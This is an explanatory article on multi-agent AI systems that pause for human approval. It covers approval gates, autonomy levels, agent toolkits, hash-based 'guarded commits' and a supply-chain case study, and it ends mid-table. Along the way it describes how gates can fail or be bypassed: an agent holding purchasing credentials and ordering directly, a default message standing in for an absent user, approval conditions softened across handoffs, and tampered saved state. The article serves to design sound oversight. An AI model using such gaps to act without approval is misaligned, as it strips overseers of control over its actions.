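# Multi-agent AI systems that return the final decision to a person

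## What these systems are and how they divide the work

Some AI systems split a task among several programs, which gather information, check it and draft a recommendation. The system then waits for a person to decide. Designers choose this arrangement for work in which facts arrive from many places at once and a wrong action would have serious consequences, such as supply-chain management and emergency response.

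For example, when a typhoon closes a port, one program reads the port authority's notice within minutes. A second looks up a manufacturer's suppliers, and their suppliers, and finds a maker of motor controllers that ships everything through that port. A third compares the stock in the warehouse with the likely length of the closure and estimates that controllers will run out two days before shipments resume. A fourth drafts a proposal to buy a week's supply from a competing supplier at a higher price. The system orders nothing until a supply-chain manager reads the proposal and approves, edits or rejects it.

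The case is invented, but its time scale is realistic. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) simulates a chain of four firms in daily steps, because port suspensions last days rather than weeks. In the simulation, a closure stops the importer's inbound shipments, but the wholesaler and the retailer keep receiving goods as long as the firms above them have stock. The manager in the example therefore has some time to think, but not much.

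Each program in the example is an *agent*, meaning that it pursues a task by reasoning, using tools and acting on the results. Today an agent usually runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Words like "reasoning" and "planning" are convenient shorthand. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use them for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and do not mean that the software thinks as humans do.

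A *specialised agent* has one role, with its own instructions and tools. AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup (2026), in *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach*, built a system of seven such agents, each with a prompt that sets its role, task limits and output format. Their news-reading agent has a tool for extracting text from web pages, and their risk agent has a calculator for supplier scores. An *orchestrator* assigns work to the specialised agents and collects their results. It is usually an agent or an ordinary program, but *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) also allows it to be a person, such as a detective who keeps control of a case and delegates the database searches.

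A *handoff* is the passing of control over a task from one agent to another or to a person. An *approval gate* is a point at which the system cannot take a given action until a person, the *reviewer*, has approved it. What the reviewer sees there, the recommendation and its supporting material, is the *evidence package*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimum list for a case that an agent passes upward:

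- the original goal, word for word
- what the agent has done, what failed and where things stand
- the reason it stopped, with the evidence for that reason
- the saved state of the work, so that it can resume without starting again
- a suggested next step, with a clear label that it is only a suggestion

That list suits an agent that is stuck. An agent at an approval gate may have finished its analysis and need only permission, so its reviewer also needs to know what approval will lead to: how many controllers the company will buy, from whom, at what price, and whether it can still cancel.

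Software agents in supply chains are older than language models. Researchers were using them to simulate the flow of materials between firms by 1998, and later applied them to joint planning, supplier selection and contract negotiation. Those agents followed rules that a designer had written in advance, within a fixed vocabulary. As late as 2022, Bi, Chen and colleagues observed in *A Model-based Multi-agent Framework to Enable an Agile Response* that existing approaches needed prior knowledge of the disruption. The agents also could not read news stories. AlMahri and colleagues point out that a person had to read them and type in the facts. Language models took over the reading, which shifted much of the remaining human work to judging the result.

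### Handoffs and approval gates

A handoff between agents need not involve a person. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, uses the word for a transfer of control to a specialist agent, which then handles the next reply. If a manager agent calls a specialist for a limited job and keeps control of the answer, OpenAI calls the arrangement "agents as tools".

Conditions can get lost in such transfers. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) sets up a test with three stages. A model with the full record identifies an obstacle, such as a missing approval; a second stage writes the handoff; a third selects an action. The model at the last stage receives the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy or the hidden record of whether anyone has given approval. If "buy only after the manager agrees" becomes "the manager may want to look at this" between the drafting agent and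 the ordering agent, an ordering agent that has only the handoff and the goal has no other source for the rule.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes handing a task to a person so that they can supply information, give feedback or take control when the stakes are high. Only some of these involve a decision, and a person who receives a recommendation may have no power over what follows. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026), which concerns the management of computing services, classifies handoffs by what is passed on. A "decision-shaping" handoff passes on objectives, evidence or candidate options and leaves the choice to the recipient. An "execution" handoff passes an intended action to a program with the privileges to carry it out. A third kind, between these two, passes on a configuration or policy. The port manager's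 proposal is decision-shaping. If the drafting agent instead sent a finished purchase order to the ordering software and copied in the manager, that would be an execution handoff, because the order would go ahead without the manager's approval.

A handoff to a person is an approval gate only if the system cannot act without the answer, which can be tested by checking what it does when the person doesn't respond. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, describes both possibilities. Under an experimental "autonomous mode", the software answers for an absent user with a default message such as "User did not respond. Continue assisting autonomously", and the agent carries on. A developer can also mark a tool, such as one that issues refunds, as always requiring approval, and the software then holds the call until a person responds. Only the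 approval requirement is a gate, because in autonomous mode the default message replaces the person's answer.

A softer variant relies on the agent to recognize when it should stop. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a stock-replenishment agent that may normally replace a supplier with a verified alternative on its own. During a disruption, the agent consults an extra rule, concludes that the risk is higher, and sends the supply chain manager the context, the proposed substitution and its reasoning. It did this correctly in all ten runs, which is encouraging but too small a sample to rule out a failure rate as high as one in four. The stop also depends on the model reaching the right conclusion each time, a weakness avoided by software that blocks the order from outside the agent.

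### How much the person is involved

Designers of these systems often say there is a *human in the loop* when the system waits for a person before it acts. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters when the person doesn't respond. If the port manager never answers, a system with a human in the loop buys nothing, while one with a human on the loop buys the controllers.

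These two labels are coarse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five finer levels, each named after the user's role. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the port closure.

| Level and user's role | How the work divides | The port closure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The manager investigates and asks the agent to search shipping notices |
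| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and do the work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | The manager telephones suppliers while the agent traces their sub-suppliers |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads; the user gives feedback and requests changes | The manager asks for an air-freight option and the agent redrafts |
| 4. Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles, including actions that need sign-off | The agents finish the proposal and ask permission to order |
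| 5. Observer | The agent acts alone; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The agents order, and the manager reads about it in the log |

The developer chooses the level, and Feng and colleagues stress that it does not follow from how capable the agent is. A very strong agent can work at level 1 if its designers make it consult the user before every step. The term "on the loop" can also cover more than level 5. The observer at level 5 can only shut everything down, whereas a human on the loop might be able to cancel a single purchase and leave the rest running.

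The port-closure design belongs at level 4, because the agents do the whole investigation unaided and then ask the manager for approval. But a manager who can send the proposal back for changes also has the powers of a level 3 consultant, and one who can rewrite it directly has those of a level 2 collaborator.

Feng and colleagues consider level 4 ideal for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions and recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work. The port closure doesn't fit neatly into level 4 because it combines dozens of small choices by agents with one expensive choice by a person. The small choices are harmless only if the manager can undo their effects at the end. If an agent drops a good supplier from the shortlist, the decision looks minor, but the manager may never learn that the supplier was an option.

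In Feng and colleagues' scale, a "user" is whoever issued the request, which may be another AI agent. An agent whose orchestrator approves its actions could therefore count as level 4 even if no human ever saw them. An approval gate, as defined above, however, requires a person.

### Three layouts

Developers can connect the same specialised agents in different ways. Microsoft offers five built-in patterns, including agents working in parallel and agents sharing a group chat. The three patterns described next differ most in where the person takes part.

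In a **fixed sequence**, each agent passes its output to the next in an order the developer has set. AlMahri and colleagues use this layout, although each agent can still choose tools and interpret what it finds within its step. Because the order is known beforehand, the developer can place a reviewer between any two steps. AlMahri and colleagues put a manager after the agent that writes the action plan, and human reviewers after the agent that looks for replacement suppliers.

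The drawback is that work flows one way. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) gives the example of a writing agent that cannot go back to the research agent for another source. In a port closure, a drafting agent that found a gap in the supplier list could not send the list back to the tracing agent, so the gap would reach the manager.

In an **orchestrator with specialists** design, a central agent breaks the task up, assigns the parts and combines the results. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a version in which a manager agent writes a plan, checks progress after every round and revises the plan when the work stalls. The developer sets limits on this process; the published example allows ten rounds. In the port closure case, the central agent could order a second trace of the suppliers if the first turned up something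 odd. This agent is also a single point of weakness because, as Reid and colleagues note, the specialists generally do not see the full task. If the orchestrator divides the task badly, all the work that follows suffers.

In this layout, the person can be involved before the agents start work or after they finish. Microsoft lets a user approve or revise the manager agent's plan before the work begins, but this approval covers only the investigation. A supply-chain manager who agrees that the agents should look into alternative suppliers has not agreed to buy from one, so the purchase needs separate approval.

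**Agents that pass control among themselves.** No orchestrator directs the run. The developer declares which agents may hand work to which others, and the agents choose among those routes during the run. The tracing agent could pass the port case to the risk agent, which could pass it back with a question. When an agent finishes its turn without handing the task on, control returns to the user by default.

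When agents are free to decide which others to call and in what order, the point at which a person comes in depends partly on those decisions. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) warns that nobody can then tell in advance whether a run will reach a required approval point before the system changes something. The system it describes limits this freedom by using a central router to send each request to the right specialist and by placing human checkpoints at fixed positions in the workflow.

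Another remedy keeps the free routing but requires approval for the action itself, as with Microsoft's approval-required tools. If every call to the ordering tool needs the manager's approval, it doesn't matter which agent makes the call or how the case reached that agent. The same requirement would also work in a fixed sequence or under an orchestrator, provided the agents have no other way to place an order.

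## How a workflow pauses for approval and then resumes

When an agent is ready to buy the motor controllers, its language model writes a *tool call*. The call contains the name of a function, such as one that places purchase orders, and the values to run it with, here the supplier, part, quantity and price. Ordinary software then reads the call and runs the function. An approval gate sits between the model writing the call and the software running the function.

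The main toolkits for building agents all use that gap in a similar way. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK, describes four steps. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool. It then returns the list of interruptions and a state it can resume from. The developer's application approves or rejects each pending call, usually by asking a person. Finally, the application restarts the same run from the saved state. The toolkits differ in the details, some of which affect how far an approval can be relied on.

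### Stopping the run and saving its state

The developer decides in advance which calls need approval. In OpenAI's toolkit, the developer either marks a tool as always needing approval or writes a short function that checks each call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* gives the example of an email tool that requires review only if the subject line contains the word "refund". An ordering tool could require review only for orders above a certain quantity. LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, instead lets the developer place an "interrupt" anywhere in the code. According to LangChain, the interrupt can also go inside a tool, where it works like Microsoft's approval-required tools.

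In a multi-agent system, a call that needs approval may come from an agent several handoffs away from the one that started the run. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the request still appears on the outermost run, so the application can collect all pending approvals in one place. By contrast, OpenAI's automatic input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and its output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither covers an ordering agent in the middle, so OpenAI tells developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

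The supply-chain manager may be in a meeting for two hours, so the software has to store the unfinished work. With OpenAI's toolkit, an application can save its state as text in a database, shut down, and continue later on another machine. LangGraph saves the state under an identifier and waits indefinitely. Microsoft's Agent Framework saves a checkpoint after each round of work, which includes the state of every component, undelivered messages, shared data and pending requests. When an application restores a checkpoint, the framework issues the pending requests again, so the question for the manager isn't lost if the server crashes.

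AutoGen, an earlier Microsoft toolkit, handled long waits less well. Its built-in stand-in for the user blocked the whole team of agents until the person replied, leaving the team in a state that Microsoft said "cannot be saved or resumed". Microsoft recommended it only for short interactions, such as clicking a button to approve something. For longer waits, an agent could hand off to the user, which ended the run. The application then saved the team's state and started a new run when the answer arrived. Microsoft (2026) describes Agent Framework as AutoGen's successor, and VentureBeat reported that AutoGen will receive fixes but no new features.

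Stored state also needs protection, because anyone who can alter it may be able to alter the pending order. Microsoft warns developers never to load checkpoints from a source that someone might have tampered with. OpenAI notes that the saved state includes the application's own data, so developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

### What the reviewer sees and can answer

By default, the request shows the reviewer only the function's name and arguments, as in Microsoft's tutorial *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*. That is enough for the tutorial's example, a weather lookup. For the controllers, the manager would see the supplier, part number, quantity and price, but nothing about the port, the warehouse stock or the other suppliers. The developer has to build the rest of the evidence package.

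In a customer-support demonstration from Microsoft (2026), three specialised agents sort requests, handle refunds and arrange replacements. The workflow pauses before any refund or replacement, and the operator sees a window with the tool's name and arguments beside a case summary that updates as the agents gather details. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, would require each request to state the reason for it, what has happened so far and what the agent needs from the person.

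The reviewer can then approve or reject the call. The run can continue after a rejection. OpenAI, for example, lets the application send the model a message with the refusal, such as "too expensive, get a quote for air freight", and the agent can try again. Some systems, such as LangGraph, also let the reviewer edit the call before it runs. The developer can specify the form of a valid answer, so a manager who types a supplier's name in the quantity field gets an error message and the order stays on hold.

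In OpenAI's toolkit, an approval normally covers a single call, but the application can also keep the tool approved for the rest of the run. This option deserves caution, because if the application applies it to the ordering tool when the manager approves one order, the manager has also approved orders that no agent has written yet. The setting stays in effect when the application saves the run and resumes it later.

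### Resuming the run

When a paused LangGraph workflow resumes, it restarts the step that contained the interrupt from the beginning, so any code before the interrupt runs a second time. If that code emails the competing supplier to reserve stock, the supplier gets two emails and may reserve twice the amount. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or to make them *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them has no further effect.

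LangGraph can also match an answer to the wrong question. When one step contains several interrupts, LangGraph matches the saved answers to them by position. If the code skips the first interrupt when the step runs again, the second interrupt receives the first answer. A manager who agreed to contact a supplier could end up approving a purchase from it. LangChain therefore tells developers to keep the order of interrupts fixed.

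The facts may also have changed during the pause, so LangChain recommends reading price, inventory and policy again after a long wait, before the action runs. The software may have changed too, if a developer replaced the model or rewrote its instructions while the request was in the manager's queue. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the saved state so that the application can resume the run with matching code.

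If a company already has a separate system for approving purchases, LangChain says the agent workflow should treat a resume message only as a sign that the operator has come back, and look up the decision in that system. If the request has changed, the workflow should submit a new one, because a resume message must not rewrite the original.

### Which actions should wait for a person

A gate on every action would leave the manager doing little else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule for choosing. The system should ask a person if any of the following holds:

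- the estimated chance of success is below a set threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own

*A2H* has a similar rule, but its third trigger is an agent getting stuck in a loop or using up its allowed steps, in which case the agent needs help more than permission.

An agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is above a threshold, which depends on the costs of a review and a mistake. Suppose that a review takes €50 of the manager's time and a wrong order costs €2,000. If the agent acts alone and is right with probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × €2,000. That equals the €50 for a review when *p* is 97.5%, so this is the threshold. In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a mistake). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided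 that the agent's estimates of its chance of being right are accurate. The paper's model also assumes that the reviewer is always right, but real reviewers sometimes make mistakes.

Accurate estimates are difficult to get. If the agent's estimates are ten percentage points too high, it will act alone when its real chance of success is only 87.5%. The expected loss is then €250, five times the cost of asking.

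DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each model made a prediction, saw its own prediction, and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In some runs, the prompt included an accuracy figure for that kind of case. The researchers used these runs to calculate the accuracy figure at which each model would pass on half its cases, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. For two other models the result was above 100%, so by this measure they would usually pass on a case even if the prompt gave an accuracy of 100%.

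The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

GPT-5-mini's share of cost-minimising choices rose from 65% to 87% when the prompt stated that an error cost four times as much as a review and the model had more room to reason. Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work through the expected costs brought its share to almost 100%, but this fell to about 84% when the prompt left out the accuracy figure and the model made one up. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better, but the rule still needs a probability. A company can estimate it for routine orders from how earlier proposals turned out, but it will have few past cases to use for a port closure that happens once in several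 years.

**Irreversibility.** This test need not rely on the model's judgement. Under *A2H*, designers flag certain actions in advance, such as transferring funds or deleting a database, and these always need approval. But few actions are clearly reversible or irreversible. A company might be able to cancel an order for free within an hour, for a fee by the evening, and not at all once the goods have left the warehouse. Some trivial actions, such as sending an email, are also irreversible, so a designer who applies the test literally will send every supplier enquiry to the manager for approval. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that search for information as they work, lists excessive interruptions and tired reviewers who approve without looking among the ways such pauses fail.

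A spending limit is easy to enforce because software only has to compare two numbers. But a limit on each order misses purchases that add up. An agent with a €5,000 limit could spend €27,000 in six orders of €4,500 just by buying stock as it found it, without trying to evade the rule. A limit on total spending per run or per day would catch this. Price is also a poor measure of harm, because a €300 order for the wrong fuse can stop the same production line as a €25,000 order for the wrong controller.

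Any one of the three tests is enough to bring in a person, so an inflated probability estimate cannot cancel a review that the flags or the spending limit require. A cautious designer can rely on the flags and the spending limit for the worst cases and use the estimate only to add reviews.

Only some developers build approval gates into their workflows. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, 7 of 35 participants had built workflows in which users confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions. One participant's agent asked before running a function that deletes a policy. Fourteen participants used checks on whether the agent had completed its task correctly. According to the study, controls that constrained agents made them less flexible, narrowed their range of actions or created more work for people.

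### Tying the approval to the action

A pause alone doesn't ensure that the company sends the order the manager approved. The agent might have another way to place orders, or the document might change between approval and purchase. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that prevents both problems.

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, the person who approved a change used to merge it into the main version with their own login, which tied the merge to the approval. In an agent system, the agent's process may hold the login while a person reviews the change on another screen. If the agent calls the merge function before the reviewer decides, the merge can go through without approval.

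A log doesn't solve this. The entry "Alice approved" doesn't show which version of the order Alice saw, which purchasing rules applied, or whether the run passed through the right gate before the order went to the supplier. The ordering software may also act without checking the log.

In the proposed design, a separate program called the *commit adapter* carries out the irreversible action, and only the adapter holds the credential for it, such as a password or access token. Each approval goes into a ledger where software can add records but cannot change existing ones. The record holds the decision, the reviewer's identity, the version of the rules, a copy of the evidence the reviewer saw, and a *hash* of the approved document. A hash is a short code computed from the document's contents, and in practice any change to the contents, even to one digit, produces a different code.

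Before it acts, the adapter checks four conditions:

1. The run passed through the required gate. Designers set out in advance which gate each route through the workflow needs, and the adapter compares this with the route that the run took. Trusted software supplies the record of the route, never the language model. An approval from a different branch of the workflow doesn't count.
2. The approval belongs to the same version of the rules, and the same starting state of the ledger, that the system fixed when it began preparing this action. A decision under last month's purchasing policy cannot authorise an order that the system began under this month's.
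3. The document is the one that the reviewer approved, which the adapter checks by comparing hashes. If the reviewer edited the document, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. Any shortcut was legitimate. The system may reuse an earlier decision if the rules are the same, the circumstances match exactly once software has removed differences in formatting, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. It may also apply an automatic rule that the policy allows, if the rule's checks pass. In both cases it must write a new record for the current action.

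If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. If the approval is missing or invalid, the action can then go back to a person for a new decision.

If the supplier's website fails after the system has recorded the approval, the adapter retries with a key derived from that record. A supplier's system that recognises such keys can treat the retry as a repeat and ship only one batch.

This works only if the agent can't reach the purchasing login. Otherwise, it can order directly without going through the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials. They describe three remedies, which a company can combine. The system can issue the adapter a short-lived token that works only for one transaction and one document. Network rules can block the agent from the supplier's ordering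 address unless the request goes through the adapter. The agent can also run in a sandbox where it can only request the action.

An attacker who takes over the agent can prevent orders but cannot forge an approval, because the agent has no access to the credential. An attacker who controls the adapter or the ledger can defeat the whole scheme. The design supports only one decision-maker per gate, so a company that requires two signatures on large purchases would have to extend it.

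### An order that changes after approval

Suppose the agents propose buying 400 controllers from the competing supplier at €62 each, for a total of €24,800. The manager reads the evidence package at 11:20 and approves the purchase. The ledger now holds the hash of a purchase order for 400 units at €62.

At 11:50 the supplier, which has also noticed the port closure, raises its price to €71. Before sending the order, the workflow reads the price again, as LangChain recommends, and updates the purchase order to €28,400. The adapter computes the new document's hash, which doesn't match the approved one, so it blocks the order and the manager gets a new request. The manager may well approve it, since a stopped production line costs more than €3,600, but the agents cannot assume approval.

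If the workflow doesn't read the price again, however, the purchase order still shows €62, its hash still matches, and all four conditions hold. The adapter then sends an order at a price the supplier no longer offers. The supplier may reject the order, or accept it and send an invoice for €71. The hash check can detect the new price only after another part of the workflow puts it into the document.

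Exact matching also blocks the order over a rise of ten cents, just as it does over a rise of nine euros. A company could add a rule that automatically accepts increases below 2% for the same part from the same supplier. Bindschaedler and colleagues would require the policy to state which cases such a rule covers, what its checks examine, which failures the checks would miss and how to reverse a mistake.

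### How far the design has been tested

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the route check. They generated 999 artificial workflow plans, left some intact, and gave others one of three faults: a missing gate, a gate of the wrong kind, or a gate that covered only some of the routes to the action. The checking program accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This shows that the program handles the faults its designers had in mind, but the test did not include attempts to break into the adapter or steal a credential.

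They then rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions in three public collections: code changes that agents wrote, machine translations for Wikipedia, and suggestions from a writing assistant. The rebuilt record reproduced the document's hash in all 252,386 cases where the collection included the document. They could also use these records to examine how many reviews the system might have skipped and how often its shortcut would have differed from the person's actual decision.

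| Collection | Past decisions | Reviews skipped by reusing decisions | Share of all decisions that differed | Reviews skipped with automatic rules added | Share of all decisions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% (no rule) | 27.6% |

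Reuse saved almost no work on code changes, because the same change rarely comes up twice. Emergency purchases are probably similar, since each closure affects different stock at different prices. A company that uses the design for these purchases should expect people to review nearly every order.

For translations, an automatic rule skipped review of short passages from low-risk subject areas if they passed checks on terminology and structure. In about 63% of the extra cases it let through, the outcome differed from the human decision. A keyword search could explain only 14% of all the disagreements on skipped translations, and in most of those a person had smoothed the wording or moved a phrase, which the rule didn't check. Editors also change acceptable sentences, so a difference isn't always an error. But Bindschaedler and colleagues consider the rule unsafe, and they could identify it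 as the cause because the ledger records which rule let each case through.

The main limit of the study is that it doesn't compare the design with any approval system in use, such as GitHub's rules for protecting the main version of a project. It therefore cannot show that guarded commits would stop bad actions that existing systems let through. The public collections also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers tested that check on invented credentials. They accept that the design would add little where a company's system already keeps equivalent records and checks.

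Even a perfect implementation cannot ensure that the decision is a good one. The four conditions establish that this document was approved based on recorded evidence, either by someone with the right authority or under a rule that the policy allows. Suppose that the competing supplier's controllers need a different connector and the agents left this out of the evidence package. The manager approves, every hash matches, and the company receives 400 controllers that it cannot install. The ledger would help an investigator find the omission afterwards, but no check on the approval record can determine whether a reviewer would have noticed it in time.

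## A supply-chain example, step by step

Carmakers know their direct suppliers (Tier 1) but usually know much less about the firms that sell to those suppliers (Tier 2), or about Tiers 3 and 4 behind them. More than a third of supply disruptions start beyond Tier 1, according to research that AlMahri and colleagues cite. Their system of seven agents takes a news article, works out which of a company's suppliers the event could affect, and proposes what to do about each one. People review the system's work at two points.

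The system needs a map of the supply network before it can start. AlMahri and colleagues used a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores companies as points and supplier relationships as links, so software can follow a chain from one firm to the next. Theirs holds 6,495 companies and 17,341 supplier relationships. For Mercedes-Benz, it lists 33 suppliers at Tier 1, 88 at Tier 2, 978 at Tier 3 and 2,467 at Tier 4. A company can buy such data from a provider like Bloomberg or build the map from its own purchasing records. The map shows the network at one point in time, so if a supplier has since switched to a new source, the agents will still trace the old one.

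### From a news article to a list of suppliers

To demonstrate the system, AlMahri and colleagues ran it on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, as if the risk department at Mercedes-Benz were using it. They gave the first agent one article, an entry from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The disruption monitoring agent classified the event as geopolitical. It listed Russia and Ukraine as the affected countries, and metals and mining, energy, and chemicals as the affected industries. It also identified palladium and neon, which chipmakers use, as supplies the war could interrupt. It passed these details on with questions a database can answer, such as which Tier 1 suppliers are in Russia.

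The knowledge graph query agent turns the questions into database searches. It matches company names to the names in the map, follows the supply links from Mercedes-Benz as far as Tier 4, and keeps the chains that run through an affected country or industry. None of the Tier 1 suppliers was in Russia or Ukraine, but Johnson Matthey, a British Tier 1 supplier, depended on the Russian mining company Norilsk Nickel, so the disruption began at Tier 2. The agent also found longer chains through Siemens and TotalEnergies. AlMahri and colleagues say these lead to Russian suppliers and name Glencore as one, but Glencore is headquartered in Switzerland. A reviewer would need to see the company names, not just "linked to Russian suppliers", to notice the discrepancy.

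Next, the product search agent takes the chains and searches the web for what each firm sells to the next. It recorded nickel, palladium and platinum for Norilsk Nickel and catalysts for Johnson Matthey. This narrows the problem to palladium for catalytic converters, which is more useful to a purchasing team than a list of exposed companies. But the agent infers these products from public web pages, and a page listing what Norilsk Nickel produces doesn't show which of those metals Johnson Matthey buys.

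The network visualiser draws the chains as an interactive diagram, with high-risk firms in red. AlMahri and colleagues list it as the fourth agent, but it needs scores from the fifth, the risk manager, to choose the colours.

The risk manager agent receives the disrupted chains, scores the Tier 1 suppliers, and passes on the ten with the highest scores. It does not score the deeper tiers because a company usually directly controls only its dealings with Tier 1. In the Mercedes-Benz case, Johnson Matthey and Siemens scored highest.

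### How a score becomes a recommendation

The risk manager's calculator is an ordinary program, so it always returns the same score for the same chains:

risk score = 0.35 × exposure breadth + 0.25 × dependency ratio + 0.20 × downstream criticality + 0.10 × supplier centrality + 0.10 × exposure depth

*Exposure breadth* counts the disrupted firms behind a Tier 1 supplier, giving more weight to those in nearer tiers. *Downstream criticality* measures how important those firms are in the whole network. (AlMahri and colleagues call the deeper tiers "downstream" here, though people in the field usually call them upstream.) *Supplier centrality* measures how well connected the Tier 1 supplier is. *Exposure depth* is the deepest disrupted tier divided by the maximum, so a disruption that reaches Tier 3 out of four scores 0.75. AlMahri and colleagues don't define the *dependency ratio*, but the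 name suggests it is the share of a supplier's own sources that the event affects.

Depth adds more to the score for a disruption four tiers away than for one at the direct supplier, even though the closer disruption would probably stop deliveries sooner. Exposure breadth partly offsets this by giving nearer tiers more weight.

A score of 0.6 or more means high risk, and the system recommends replacing the supplier. It recommends closer monitoring for scores from 0.45 to 0.59 and no change for scores below 0.45. A company can adjust these thresholds to match how much risk it is willing to accept.

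Suppose a Tier 1 supplier has the values in the table below. The last column shows how far each value would have to fall, with the others unchanged, to change the recommendation.

| Component | Weight | Value | Contribution | "Replace" becomes "monitor" below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure breadth | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.280 | 0.70 |
| Dependency ratio | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.46 |
| Downstream criticality | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
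| Supplier centrality | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | no value |
| Exposure depth | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **0.635** | |

The supplier scores 0.635, so the system recommends replacing it. If the dependency ratio were 0.4 instead of 0.6, its contribution would fall from 0.15 to 0.10 and the total to 0.585. The system would then recommend keeping the supplier and watching it more closely, so one out-of-date entry in the supplier map could change the recommendation.

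A reviewer who sees only "high risk: replace" cannot tell that the case is close, and the score of 0.635 helps only if the reviewer also knows that the threshold is 0.6. The risk manager agent passes on each component's contribution to the score, and the agent that writes the plan has instructions to cite the supplier's risk figures. But those instructions don't require it to state how near the score is to a threshold, or what would move it across. A developer could add one line to the evidence package: "Replace, by a margin of 0.035; changes to 'monitor' if the dependency ratio is below 0.46 (now 0.60, from March records)." The reviewer could then ask someone to check that ratio before the company drops the supplier.

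The manager also needs to know how long the disruption will last, how much stock the company holds, and how much a change of supplier would cost. None of the formula's five components measures these. A three-day port closure and a three-month one would produce the same score if they affected the same firms. But in the port-closure example, the case for buying controllers depended on the length of the closure and the stock in the warehouse.

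The Mercedes-Benz case study may not have used this formula. One of its captions describes a score that is 70% centrality and 30% a weight for nearness of tier. All Tier 1 suppliers have the same tier weight, so their ranking would depend only on how well connected each firm is. Siemens could then rank near the top because it is a large company with many links, regardless of its exposure to Russia.

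### The two human reviews

The sixth agent acts as chief supply chain officer. It receives the scores and the disrupted chains and writes the action plan. The thresholds determine the basic action for each supplier. The language model writes the summary, the justification and the tasks, and gives each task an owner and a deadline. For Mercedes-Benz, the agent recommended buying catalysts from a second source, negotiating more flexible contracts, and transferring more of the financial risk to other parties.

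The first human review happens at this step. The reviewer can approve, revise or override the plan. If an approved plan calls for a new supplier, it goes on to the alternative sourcing agent. This approval authorises only a search, so giving it by mistake does little harm at this point. The company could lose more from a mistaken rejection, because it would not learn what alternatives it had.

The alternative sourcing agent searches the web for other makers of the same product. It has the knowledge graph query agent trace each candidate's own suppliers and check that the same disruption doesn't affect them. It proposed Umicore, a Belgian chemicals company, and found no Russian firms among its suppliers. People then validate the candidates in the second human review.

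"No Russian firms" is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent is instructed to check a candidate's chain to Tier 3, while the original trace goes to Tier 4. The agent also finds candidates on the open web, so some of them may barely appear in the map, and a firm with no recorded suppliers would pass the check. The reviewer therefore needs to see both the result and how many of Umicore's suppliers the map contains at each tier.

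The agents' tools can read web pages, search, query the database, calculate and draw, but none can send an order or change a contract, so neither review releases a purchase. The first review is an approval gate because the search waits for it. The second comes at the end of the system's work, and people do the rest. If a company added an ordering tool, it would need its own gate. AlMahri and colleagues say that replacing a supplier needs executive approval and legal review, and in some industries, such as medical devices, a regulator's approval too.

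### What the evaluation measured

Two specialists in supply-chain risk wrote 30 test scenarios, ten each for Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Fifteen involved economic crises, and the rest involved geopolitical events, strikes, natural disasters and cyberattacks. Half of the disruptions began at Tier 4. Seven scenarios affected no supplier in the map and tested whether the system would raise a false alarm. Experts then did the agents' work by hand to produce the correct answers.

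AlMahri and colleagues report the results mainly as *F1 scores*, which combine *precision* (the share of an agent's answers that are correct) and *recall* (the share of the correct answers that the agent found). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. If an agent names eight suppliers, all correctly, but misses two others, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 score is about 0.89. The figures below are averages over the scenarios.

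| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
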